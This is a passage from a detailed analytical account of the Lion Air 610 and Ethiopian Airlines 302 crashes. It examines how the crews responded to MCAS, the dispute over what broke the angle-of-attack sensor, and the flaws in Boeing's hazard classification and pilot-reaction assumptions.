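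The first officer asked the captain whether he wanted to return and got no answer. He then asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. Radar controllers get that figure from the aircraft's own transponder, so their reply could not show which altimeter was right.

At 23:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and the trim ran nose-down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain pulled back within two seconds, which would have stopped the trim on earlier 737s. Eight seconds into the trim movement, he asked for the flaps to go back to position 1, then trimmed nose-up for five seconds, which recovered 0.9 units. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

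The crew had unknowingly kept MCAS from acting for more than two and a half minutes by extending the flaps. The captain may have been undoing the last thing they had changed. Some automatic nose-down trim continued during that time, presumably from the ordinary Speed Trim function. At 23:24:52, the flaps began to retract again. The voice recorder contains no discussion of the change. The flaps were fully up at 23:25:27, and MCAS started in the same second.

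### Twenty-one corrections

KNKT's chronology lists 26 MCAS activations from that moment to the end of the recording, 21 before the captain asked the first officer to take over and 5 after. The earlier activation at 23:22:33 brings the total for the flight to 27.

The captain responded to the activations by trimming nose-up, usually for three to nine seconds. Most of his corrections brought the trim back above 5 units, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, though its altitude was never steady.

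Based on the durations in the chronology, the captain's corrections fell slightly short of offsetting MCAS. Over these 21 activations, MCAS ran for about 96 seconds, and he trimmed nose-up for about two minutes, well over a third of the time. At 0.27 degrees per second for MCAS and 0.2 for the thumb switches, that comes to about 26 degrees nose-down and 25 degrees nose-up. These totals are rough because the times are rounded to whole seconds, but they agree with the recorded trim, which was 6.2 units after the first of these corrections and 4.8 after the last.

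Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The captain had first asked for its memory items, the steps pilots must know by heart, at 23:21:37. The first officer did not perform them, and he found the right page only after more than three and a half minutes. The checklist could not have helped much, because one step required the crew to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was "in trim and stabilized", which MCAS prevented. Under the same step, an indicator counted as unreliable if it was more than 20 knots away from a figure in a table, and the two pilots' speeds differed by only about 15. The instruction to use the cutout switches was in a different checklist, Runaway Stabilizer, which this crew never opened.

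Controllers also gave the crew eight heading changes after the first officer reported a flight control problem. The pilots had not declared an emergency, nor had they made an urgency call as the captain of flight 043 had. The controllers' procedures did not class a flight control problem as an emergency. The first officer handled most of these calls while reading the checklist aloud. At 23:28:18 the captain sent for a Lion Air engineer travelling as a passenger.

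### The last minute

At 23:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control. He did not mention that he had been trimming nose-up every few seconds to keep the aircraft level. The first officer trimmed for three seconds, said he had control, and faced his first MCAS activation at 23:31:00.

| Time (UTC) | Stabilizer movement | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
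| 23:30:49 | First officer nose-up, 3 s | 5.4 | |
| 23:31:00 | MCAS nose-down, 8 s | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:08 | First officer nose-up, 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 s, then first officer, 1 s | 2.9 | 65 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer nose-up, 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 s | 1.3 | 82 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer nose-up, 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS nose-down, 4 s | 0.3 | 93 |

After he accepted control, the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10 seconds in total, including a last two-second input at 23:31:46. By then MCAS had trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds, which would have taken about 31 seconds on the thumb switches to cancel. The captain had countered MCAS with those switches, but the first officer tried to make up the difference by pulling on the column, with a force that reached 103 pounds (about 46 kilograms).

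The captain had turned to the radio, where he told the controller that all the instruments showed different altitudes and asked for other traffic to stay 3,000 feet above and below. The first officer exclaimed twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was OK. Ten seconds later, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS activated once more at 23:31:53, and the flight data recording ended a second later.

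KNKT concluded that the captain's training or experience had enabled him to recognise the need for sustained nose-up trim, while the first officer's had not. The first officer's training file partly supports this. In 2016, an examiner noted that he had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand, and in 2017 another wrote that he had the wrong idea of how to recover from a stall.

Still, the captain's own first response was similar to the first officer's. MCAS trimmed the nose down by 2.3 units, he trimmed back 0.9, and the aircraft kept descending. But the crew then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS and gave him time, and he later had 21 more activations to practise on. The first officer had one minute, with the flaps up throughout. The captain had not told him how the aircraft was handling, which was the information he most needed. This broke no rule, because Lion Air's manual did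 not require a pilot to describe the handling when giving up control.

### How the Indonesian report divides the causes

KNKT found faults in the aircraft's design, its maintenance, the pilots' training and the way the crew worked together. Its main finding on design was that one bad sensor could set off MCAS, and that the aircraft had been certified with this weakness. The fault was harder to recognise because the AOA DISAGREE message was missing and the manuals did not mention MCAS.

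Investigators also found maintenance problems beyond the faulty sensor. Lion Air counted a defect as repetitive if it occurred twice in 30 days, but the company that maintained its aircraft waited for a third occurrence. None of the log pages investigators received contained the fault codes that would have led engineers directly to the right procedure. An earlier crew had also taken off from Manado with the captain's airspeed and altitude indications already missing, which broke company rules.

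Lion Air had responded to the first officer's weak results with briefings and repeat exercises, which KNKT judged ineffective because the same difficulties kept returning. Boeing also contributed to the failure in training. It relied on pilots to remember the runaway stabilizer procedure from the older 737, and the course for moving to the MAX did not review it.

The captain never clearly divided the work. Under the airline's manual, the pilot flying was to handle the radio in an emergency so that the other pilot could concentrate on the checklist, but on flight 610 the first officer did both until the handover. Each pilot became absorbed in his own task. The first officer did not see how much the captain was trimming, and the captain did not check whether the first officer had done the memory items.

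The report lists nine contributing factors. It defines these as events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe (quoted in Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The chief investigator went further, saying that if any one of the nine had been absent, perhaps the accident would not have happened (quoted in Karmini and Mason, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*).

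That may be true, but the nine factors were not equally important. A better handover might have given the crew a few more minutes, and a complete log entry might have led to another inspection of the aircraft. But if MCAS had compared the two sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, neither crew would have had to counteract it, however poor the repair, the log or the teamwork.

### What the two flights show about pilot skill

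Flight 043 showed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could recover from this fault. In December 2018, an investigation team found in Boeing's engineering simulator that the aircraft stayed controllable as long as the pilots countered MCAS with the thumb switches, and that the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem. When they made only short trim inputs, as on flight 610, they could not hold altitude. But the people in the simulator knew the fault was coming, so these tests don't establish how often an ordinary crew would recover.

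The captain of flight 610 handled the aircraft at least as well as the pilots of flight 043, who survived. He countered 21 activations in a row, while they faced 12 before the switches ended the problem. But he did not diagnose the problem. The captain of flight 043 did so after handing over the controls, with a third pilot watching, whereas the captain of flight 610 was busy making the corrections that kept the aircraft in the air. His skill at trimming may even have hidden the problem from the first officer.

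The training records cannot settle the matter either. KNKT described the weaknesses recorded in the files of the two pilots who died, but gave no such history for the crew who landed. Without the other crew's files, nobody can tell whether the examiners' critical remarks were worse than usual, though such remarks look like an explanation after a crash.

Chance also contributed to the accident. MCAS acted on flight 043, so the left flight control computer must have been active. If the aircraft had stayed powered overnight, control would have switched to the right computer for flight 610. That computer used the working sensor, so MCAS would not have pushed the nose down.

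## Ethiopian Airlines 302: the switches thrown and then restored

Eight days after Lion Air 610 crashed, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for the MAX operating manual. The next day, 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required a matching change to the flight manual. Both referred pilots to the existing Runaway Stabilizer checklist. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 used the cutout switches about 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, but the plane still crashed. The crew of Lion Air 043, who had no such guidance, had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to use them and landed safely.

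### What Boeing told pilots, and what it left out

SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an accident summary in an online safety library, reproduces the main passage of the bulletin. Boeing warned that if the angle-of-attack data were wrong, the trim system could move the stabilizer nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the thumb switches, but it might start again five seconds after they let go, and the cycles would continue until they moved both cutout switches. Boeing added that the stabilizer could reach its nose-down limit unless the pilots fully counteracted each movement and also used the cutout switches.

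This was far more than the Lion Air crews had known. But Boeing did not name MCAS in the bulletin or mention that the movements happened only with the flaps up. A pilot who knew that could have kept MCAS inactive by leaving the flaps partly extended, as the captain of Lion Air 610 had unknowingly done for a while. Most pilots first read the name MCAS in a later message from Boeing to airlines, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* (2020).

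Boeing told pilots that the fault could occur only in manual flight. SKYbrary notes that Boeing's training manual also recommended using the automatic systems as much as possible to reduce workload when something went wrong. A pilot who remembered both points had some reason to want the autopilot on.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* explains that regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through Logipad, an electronic document system. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, objected in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that this gave the airline no way to check that pilots had read and understood them. The airline had also sent Boeing questions about the new guidance,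 and the Ethiopian investigators concluded that Boeing had failed to address the critical ones.

### From lift-off to the first activation

The captain, who was flying, was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found in its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), that everything was normal until 05:38:44 UTC (8:38 a.m. in Addis Ababa), just after lift-off.

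The left angle-of-attack reading then dipped to 11.1 degrees, jumped to 35.7, and reached 74.5 within three quarters of a second. The right sensor never read more than 15.3 degrees. Unlike the miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air 610, the left sensor had worked normally until it failed in flight.

The captain's column began to shake, and the airspeed and altitude on his display fell below the true values. Four seconds after the jump, the master caution and anti-ice lights came on because the heater in the left vane had stopped drawing current. These lights were the only direct sign in the cockpit of a problem with the sensor. The first officer called them out and the captain acknowledged them, but they did not look up the details until four minutes later, when both read out "left alpha vane".

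A pilot who feels the stick shaker should hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, and lower the nose. The captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8, but he left the autothrottle on and tried to engage the autopilot. The first two attempts failed, and the third succeeded at 05:39:23.

The autopilot was also using the false data. The stall-warning computer had calculated a minimum safe speed far above the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. It trimmed from 5.6 to 4.6 units, and the aircraft stopped climbing and began to descend. After 32 seconds the autopilot disconnected. Meanwhile, the captain had called for the flaps to come up. They finished retracting at 05:40:00, and MCAS started at once.

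The engines were still at take-off thrust. Normally the autothrottle would have reduced it during the climb, but the flight management computer had detected too large a difference between the left and right airspeeds and stopped sending valid thrust targets. The crew received no alert about this. The engines stayed at about 94 per cent of maximum fan speed for almost the whole flight.

### Two activations and a cutout

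| Time (UTC) | Stabilizer movement | Trim afterwards (units) | Pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS nose-down, 9 s | 2.1 | about 90 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain nose-up, 2 s | 2.3 | |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS nose-down, about 7 s | 0.4 | |
| 05:40:28 | Captain nose-up, 9 s | 2.3 | 80 |
| 05:40:38 | None: crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 | |
| 05:40:43 | None: MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 | |

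The first activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, and the captain trimmed back only 0.2 degrees. His second correction was much longer and cancelled the second activation almost exactly, but BEA observed that the crew had still not trimmed out the first.

During that second correction, the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The timing suggests that the cutout may have ended the correction. The flight recorder registers a pilot's electric trim command only while both cutout switches are in their normal position, so the recorded command may end at the cutout rather than when the captain released the thumb switches. Either way, the cutout left the stabilizer about 2.5 units too far nose-down for the aircraft's speed. Another 12 or 13 seconds of nose-up trim at the thumb switches' usual rate would have removed the error.

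Five seconds after the captain's trim input ended, MCAS issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move. The crew had stopped MCAS from moving it, as Boeing had said they could. The aircraft was then 1,500 feet above the airfield at 332 knots, and one pilot alone could not keep the nose up for long.

### Why the hand wheel would not turn

The captain repeatedly asked the first officer to pull with him. The nose rose when both pulled but sank again when only one did. The force varied between 80 and 110 pounds. At 05:41:21 the speed passed 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and a warning clacker sounded from then until the end of the flight.

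At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try trimming by hand. The voice recorder picked up a click like the trim wheel's handle folding out, and about five seconds later the first officer reported that this was not working either.

The wheel turns a long screw, the jackscrew, which raises or lowers the front edge of the stabilizer. To trim nose-up, the front edge has to come down. But a pilot holding the nose up with the column has raised the elevator, so the air is pushing the rear of the tail down. Because that force acts behind the stabilizer's pivot, it tends to lift the front edge, working against the wheel. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, explained in The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations* (2019) that this load can effectively paralyse the jackscrew.

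Higher speed makes the problem worse because air loads grow roughly with the square of airspeed. The same elevator deflection produces about 2.4 times as much force at 340 knots as at 220. The pilot who pulls to keep the aircraft level therefore makes the trim wheel harder for the other pilot to turn, even though each depends on the other.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *ET 302 AIB Interim Investigation Report March 9 2020* (2020) describes tests of the trim wheel on a Boeing test rig in Seattle. The rig could reproduce a mistrim of only 1.5 units, too little to test the accident condition directly. The last row of the table gives Boeing's calculation of the force the first officer faced, as reported by Aviation Week.

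| Condition | Force on the wheel (pounds) | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 | Jerky and tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30–40 | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
| 340 knots, about 2.5 units out of trim | 42–53 | Calculated, not tested |

Trimming by hand required time as well as force. One unit of trim takes about 15 turns of the wheel, so the first officer needed about 40. Even at one turn per second, someone would have had to hold the aircraft up for another 40 seconds while he worked.

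In Addis Ababa, investigators also tried the trim wheel in the airline's MAX simulator. With the trim at 2.5 units, two pilots together could not move the wheel at 250 or 300 knots. At 220 knots they could barely move it and did not complete one turn. Slowing down gave limited help because it reduced the air loads but meant the pilots would have had to turn the wheel further. A slower aircraft needs more nose-up trim, and this one needed 6.8 units at 220 knots compared with 5.3 at 300.

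Boeing's 1982 procedures for the 737-200 gave pilots a way around this, a "roller coaster" technique to use if other methods failed. Pilots would let the column go forward to relieve the load, turn the trim wheel quickly for a few moments, pull the nose up again, and repeat. The Air Current found that Boeing had dropped the detailed instructions from the manuals for later 737s, which said only that in extreme cases pilots might need to relieve the air loads "aerodynamically".

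*Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, a forum post quoting Aviation Week, describes an American MAX crew who flew a similar scenario in a simulator. Their first officer could not complete a turn of the wheel either, and they had to use the roller coaster technique to regain control. The aircraft loses height each time the pilots let the nose drop. At the cutout, the Ethiopian crew had 1,500 feet to lose and a ground-proximity warning had just stopped sounding, so letting go of the column would have been frightening even for a pilot who had practised it.

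### "Put them up"

For two and a half minutes the pilots pulled back on the control columns to hold the aircraft up. They wanted to reach 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude in that area. By 05:43 they were about 6,200 feet above the airfield, or almost 13,900 feet above sea level, but they were pulling with an average force of 94 pounds and the climb had almost stopped.

At 05:43:04 the captain said the pitch was not enough. Four seconds later he said "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches returning to normal. The checklist required the switches to stay in cutout for the rest of the flight. According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian investigators thought the crew were probably looking for another way to relieve the force on the control column. The NTSB said the available evidence did not explain the decision.

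The Ethiopian explanation seems likely, because the crew next trimmed nose-up. The recorder shows two brief inputs, which moved the stabilizer from 2.1 to 2.3 units. That small movement is evidence that the electric motor could still move the stabilizer even at 367 knots, when the first officer could not move it by hand. If the crew had held the thumb switch for about 13 seconds and then used the cutout again, the aircraft would probably have been controllable.

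Instead they tried to engage the autopilot, perhaps for the same relief. They were pulling far harder than the 5 pounds it allows, so it disconnected immediately. At 05:43:21, which the bureau puts about five seconds after the last trim input, MCAS acted for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0 in five seconds. The recorder shows no further nose-up trim.

Near the end of this activation, the pull on the column fell from 100 to 78 pounds over 3.5 seconds, while the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The pilots pulled harder again, but the dive steepened. The final report gives their greatest force as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 in its detailed account. The recording ended 23 seconds after the activation began, with the aircraft more than 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots.

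The captain of Lion Air 043 had also turned the electric trim back on, but he had time to turn it off again. His aircraft was not accelerating at take-off thrust, and his crew could still use the hand wheel. The crew of flight 302 had almost no time to notice the mistake and reverse it.

### What broke the sensor

Nobody recovered the left sensor. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau suspected an electrical fault and questioned how Boeing had installed and tested the wiring during production. It based this on earlier problems with the aircraft, none of which a bird could have caused. Eighteen days after delivery, pilots reported wildly fluctuating altitude and vertical-speed readings, and a few days later an uncommanded roll with the autopilot on. Shortly before the accident, the auxiliary power unit shut itself down and a power outlet in the cockpit failed.

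The NTSB believed that something, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and broken it off. The sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, investigated using wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the sensor could break. According to BEA, Collins concluded that only an impact could explain the data, because an impact would separate the vane from its hub and tear the heater wires.

The Ethiopian investigators' own interim findings support this. Both measuring devices inside the sensor shifted together, and the heater failed at the same time. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau wrote that the timing was consistent with a single event.

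A broken vane explains all of this simply. Both devices measure the same shaft, so if the shaft turns, both readings change. Without the vane, the sensor's counterweight, which normally balances it, could swing the shaft to a false angle. An electrical fault would have had to corrupt two separate signals in the same way and cut off the heater, without causing the missing or abnormal voltages that the left air-data computer checks for. The computer never rejected the sensor's output.

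The bureau replied that Collins had not examined damaged wiring, poor grounding, electromagnetic interference or other power problems, so the bureau could not verify the company's conclusion. It also pointed to the lack of bird remains. Investigators walked about 3,000 feet of the runway and 150 feet to either side and found neither a bird nor a piece of the vane. Staff who keep birds away from the runway had found nothing either.

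The search is weak evidence against a bird strike. It covered part of a 12,400-foot runway, and the NTSB described it as partial and a week late, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings*. Airport staff also routinely removed dead animals to avoid attracting others. The complaint about Collins is fairer, since a company investigating its own sensor has an interest in the answer. But nobody has described an electrical fault that would produce the whole pattern, which an impact would easily produce. Boeing's design was vulnerable in either case, because MCAS acted on one sensor's readings.

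### MCAS alone, or MCAS and the crew

The Ethiopian report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, based on a false angle-of-attack reading, and MCAS's "unrecoverable activation system". It also lists ten contributing factors, which SKYbrary reproduces. All ten concern the aircraft's design or Boeing's analysis, training and communication.

The NTSB and BEA agreed that MCAS was part of the cause. But they had asked the bureau since January 2021 to examine the crew's performance more closely, and when it did not do so to their satisfaction, they asked it to attach their comments to the report. The bureau published the report in December 2022 without them, so both agencies published their comments themselves. BEA also complained that the bureau had removed parts of the cockpit transcript that showed the first officer's difficulties. Without those parts, it is harder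 for outsiders to judge how the two pilots worked together.

The NTSB wanted to add the crew's "inadequate use of manual electric trim and management of thrust" as a cause. Its best argument concerns the trim. Until the crew used the cutout switches, the thumb switches worked and overrode MCAS, and Boeing had told pilots in a bulletin to counteract the stabilizer movement completely. Over the first two activations, the captain trimmed for 11 seconds, while MCAS trimmed for about 16 seconds at a faster rate. The BEA added that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim until they had relieved the force on the control column. Those crews were expecting the fault, though, and the captain of Lion Air 610 also trimmed too little after MCAS first activated on his flight.

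BEA noted that the checklist for unreliable airspeed would have had the crew turn off the autothrottle and set 80 per cent thrust before MCAS acted, which would have kept the speed down and given them more time. BEA thought the pilots had probably never noticed the messages that called for this checklist, since neither mentioned them. Later, the overspeed clacker sounded for more than two minutes, and they should have reduced thrust. But the red-and-black band that marks both dangerously low and dangerously high speeds covered the captain's whole speed display, his column was still shaking to warn of a stall, and he was struggling to climb.

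Less thrust might not have been enough by that point. When pilots in the airline's simulator started with the trim at 2.3 units and the electric trim cut out, they could not return to land using the elevator alone, even though they adjusted the thrust by hand. This is the best evidence for the Ethiopian position. The crew had followed the bulletin's central instruction, which left them unable to trim the aircraft. Turning the electric trim back on broke the rules, but it restored the only practical way they knew to move the stabilizer.

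A long press on the thumb switch would have worked both before the crew threw the cutout switches and after they restored them, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a word for MCAS. The word reasonably describes the two and a half minutes in between, at least for pilots who had never learned the roller coaster technique. The NTSB was right that the available procedures could have saved the aircraft, but only if the pilots had trimmed almost fully before using the cutout switches.

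The NTSB also blamed Ethiopian Airlines for failing to prepare its crews to respond as the bulletin and directive required. BEA's criticism of Logipad supports this, but the regulators had asked airlines only to pass on the instructions. The first officer also promptly suggested the cutout, which shows that he knew at least the central instruction. He had probably never felt how heavy the trim wheel could become. Even a session in the airline's simulator might not have prepared him fully, because the investigators found that at 340 knots the trim wheel was harder to turn on Boeing's rig than in the simulator.

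## Why the safety analysis accepted the design

Six years before the Lion Air crash, Boeing's engineers rated the danger of MCAS moving the stabilizer by mistake as "major", the second-lowest of four classes. They based the rating on the belief that pilots would quickly notice the movement and trim it out. The rating made a single angle-of-attack sensor acceptable, and it meant Boeing did not have to analyze in detail what could cause a false activation.

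### The four hazard classes

Early in a design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or acted when it should not. They classify each failure by its effects, and the class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly they must analyse its causes.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Detailed failure analysis |
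|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | Not required |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | Not generally required |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | Required |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | Required |

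The definitions and most of the figures come from KNKT. The figure for minor failures comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which says Boeing applied it to the loss of MCAS. The 1988 FAA circular that Boeing followed names only three classes, without "hazardous". KNKT gives one in 10 million for a major failure when it summarizes that circular, but uses one in 100,000 in its analysis of MCAS.

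The detailed analysis takes two forms. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component and traces the effects of its failure up through the system. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works down to the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. In a fault tree for "MCAS moves the stabilizer by mistake", a single sensor reading too high would have been enough to cause it.

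KNKT argues that these analyses could have exposed the dependence on one sensor, and they probably would have, but some people at Boeing had already noticed it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down on the accident flights, because the computers accepted the false readings as valid.

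A fault tree might not have changed the design if the hazard rating had stayed at major. Angle-of-attack sensors fail much less often than once in 100,000 flight hours, so a single-sensor design would have met the limit for that rating. KNKT notes that Boeing could have considered a second input, but the major rating did not require one.

Boeing rated a false activation as major in the normal flight envelope, where airliners spend nearly all their time, and gave it the higher rating of hazardous in the part of the envelope that includes unusually tight turns. To meet the limit of one in 10 million for the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope. The failure itself could then happen once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as the major rating allowed, so the hazardous rating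 did not make the requirement any stricter. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure is meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way is not standard industry practice.

### What Boeing tried in the simulator

In late 2012, pilots tested the hazard in Boeing's full-motion engineering simulator. They flew a tight turn in which the stabilizer ran away as MCAS activated, and they recovered from a similar runaway in level flight. The tests covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees, which was the limit for one activation at the time, and a runaway lasting three seconds. The pilots could counter the movement with the elevator alone. Boeing concluded that the thumb switches would help and that the cutout switches were available but unnecessary.

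The engineers commanded the stabilizer to move directly, without simulating a false sensor reading. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier, but the stick shaker did not activate and the airspeed and altitude readings did not disagree. Boeing said it was testing how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause. This is a reasonable test of whether a pilot can hold the aircraft, but it gives little idea of whether a pilot will notice the trim wheel while the column is shaking and the instruments disagree.

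Boeing reviewed the rating in March 2016, when it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator. Its factual chapter says they did and rated it only minor, but its analysis and findings say the simulator tests never included 2.5 degrees. The NTSB mentions a new evaluation by pilots but does not give the size of the movement. Neither agency describes a test of repeated activations, or of the full set of warnings that a false sensor reading would cause.

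Boeing kept the overall rating at major because it regarded high speed as the critical case, and the high-speed limit had barely changed. That reasoning works for one activation, but with several, the size of each movement matters more. Moving a level stabilizer to its nose-down stop would have taken seven activations at the old limit of 0.6 degrees, but took only two at the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

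Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that the pilot would trim the aircraft fully after each. The House committee found that in June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated activations, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. A colleague did not think it was a safety issue, except that pilots fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as later happened to the first officer of Lion Air 610.

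Boeing also had evidence that the rating depended on how quickly the pilot reacted. In a simulator session in November 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. Boeing's internal record listed a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds. Boeing included the test pilot's slow response in successive versions of this record between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA about it, since no rule specifically required disclosure.

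One slow run is enough to show that the same failure could move from the second-lowest class to the highest within about six seconds. It does not show how often airline pilots would take 10 seconds, so Boeing needed good evidence about how quickly ordinary pilots would react.

### The assumed pilot and the recorded ones

The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used for flight-control failures on all its models. KNKT adds the expectation that pilots would respond within three seconds. All were consistent with FAA rules or guidance.

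| What Boeing assumed | What the flight recorders show |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise a stabilizer movement they did not command | Lion Air 043's crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to identify a runaway, and Lion Air 610's never did. Ethiopian 302's took about 38 seconds, after Boeing had described the fault in a bulletin |
| They respond within 3 seconds | Lion Air 610's captain pulled the column within 2 seconds but did not use the thumb switches until the 10-second movement had ended |
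| They need no exceptional skill or strength | The pull reached 103 pounds on Lion Air 610 and at least 110 on Ethiopian 302. The short-term limit is 75 |
| They immediately trim away the force on the column | The first correction recovered 0.9 of 2.3 units on Lion Air 610, and 0.2 of 2.5 on Ethiopian 302 |
| They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised | Lion Air 043's crew did so after 12 activations. Lion Air 610's did not. Ethiopian 302's used the cutout switches while far out of trim and later restored them |

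The reaction-time assumption was partly correct. Both Lion Air captains reacted to the first MCAS activation within about three seconds, but they did so by pulling on the column. KNKT observes that they were responding to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS, which they did not know existed. Because pulling is the natural first response, KNKT considers the later use of the trim switches understandable.

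The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked into where the three-second figure came from. FAA guidance often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. Test pilots were supposed to wait those four seconds before recovering, to allow for pilots who would not be expecting the fault. Manufacturers then seem to have treated this test delay as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

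The panel found no studies that supported these times, but it did find a NASA study in which qualified airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. The three-second figure goes back at least to a 1968 circular, written when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers also had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use one second for a confusing failure without evidence.

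The assumption about trimming was circular. FAA guidance allowed high forces on the column for a short time on the assumption that the pilot would immediately trim them away. An engineer who accepted this did not have to ask what would happen if the pilot kept pulling, as the pilots did on both accident flights.

Boeing also expected that MAX pilots would have experience on the older 737 and know its procedures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found this assumption unwarranted. Air Canada, for example, bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian 302 had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

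KNKT points out that the safety analysis left out human error, even when it relied on the crew to contain a failure. Engineers estimated how often a component would fail but treated the pilots' correct response as certain.

### How reliable was one sensor?

According to KNKT, Boeing reported 25 cases in 17 years in which a 737's stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of angle-of-attack sensor failures. (KNKT's table of Boeing's records lists 27.) The 25 cases occurred over more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 9.6 million hours. Since each aircraft has two sensors, that is about one per 19 million sensor hours.

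The sensor failure rate for the MAX was much higher. KNKT estimated that the fleet had flown 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash, assuming roughly 250 aircraft with an average of 2,000 flight hours each. With two sensors per aircraft, this gives one failure in a million sensor hours. MCAS used one sensor on each flight, so the chance that the sensor in use would fail was also one in a million per flight hour. KNKT found that this was ten times the limit of one in 10 million for a hazardous failure.

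One event cannot support that conclusion. If the true rate had been one failure in 10 million sensor hours, the chance of seeing at least one in a million hours would have been almost 10 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one failure in 180,000 sensor hours to one in 40 million. The Ethiopian crash strengthens the case. Even if the fleet had doubled its hours by then, the chance of two or more failures at the permitted rate would have been below 2 per cent. But the two failures had different causes, a bad repair and probably a bird strike, and neither shows that the sensor was poorly made.

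The longer record is better evidence, but it does not support KNKT's argument. One event in 19 million sensor hours is within the limit for a hazardous failure, so by failure rate alone, a single sensor might have passed even with a hazardous rating. The true rate could be higher, because the record may leave out failures later in flight or cases that airlines did not report to Boeing. KNKT argues more convincingly that a function with a hazardous failure would generally take measurements from two sensors.

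A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design, because even the longer record implies a failure rate about 50 times the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The crucial mistake was therefore more in rating the effects of a sensor failure than in estimating how often one would happen. Under the major rating, the MAX fleet could have had five false activations in its first 500,000 flight hours and stayed within the limit.

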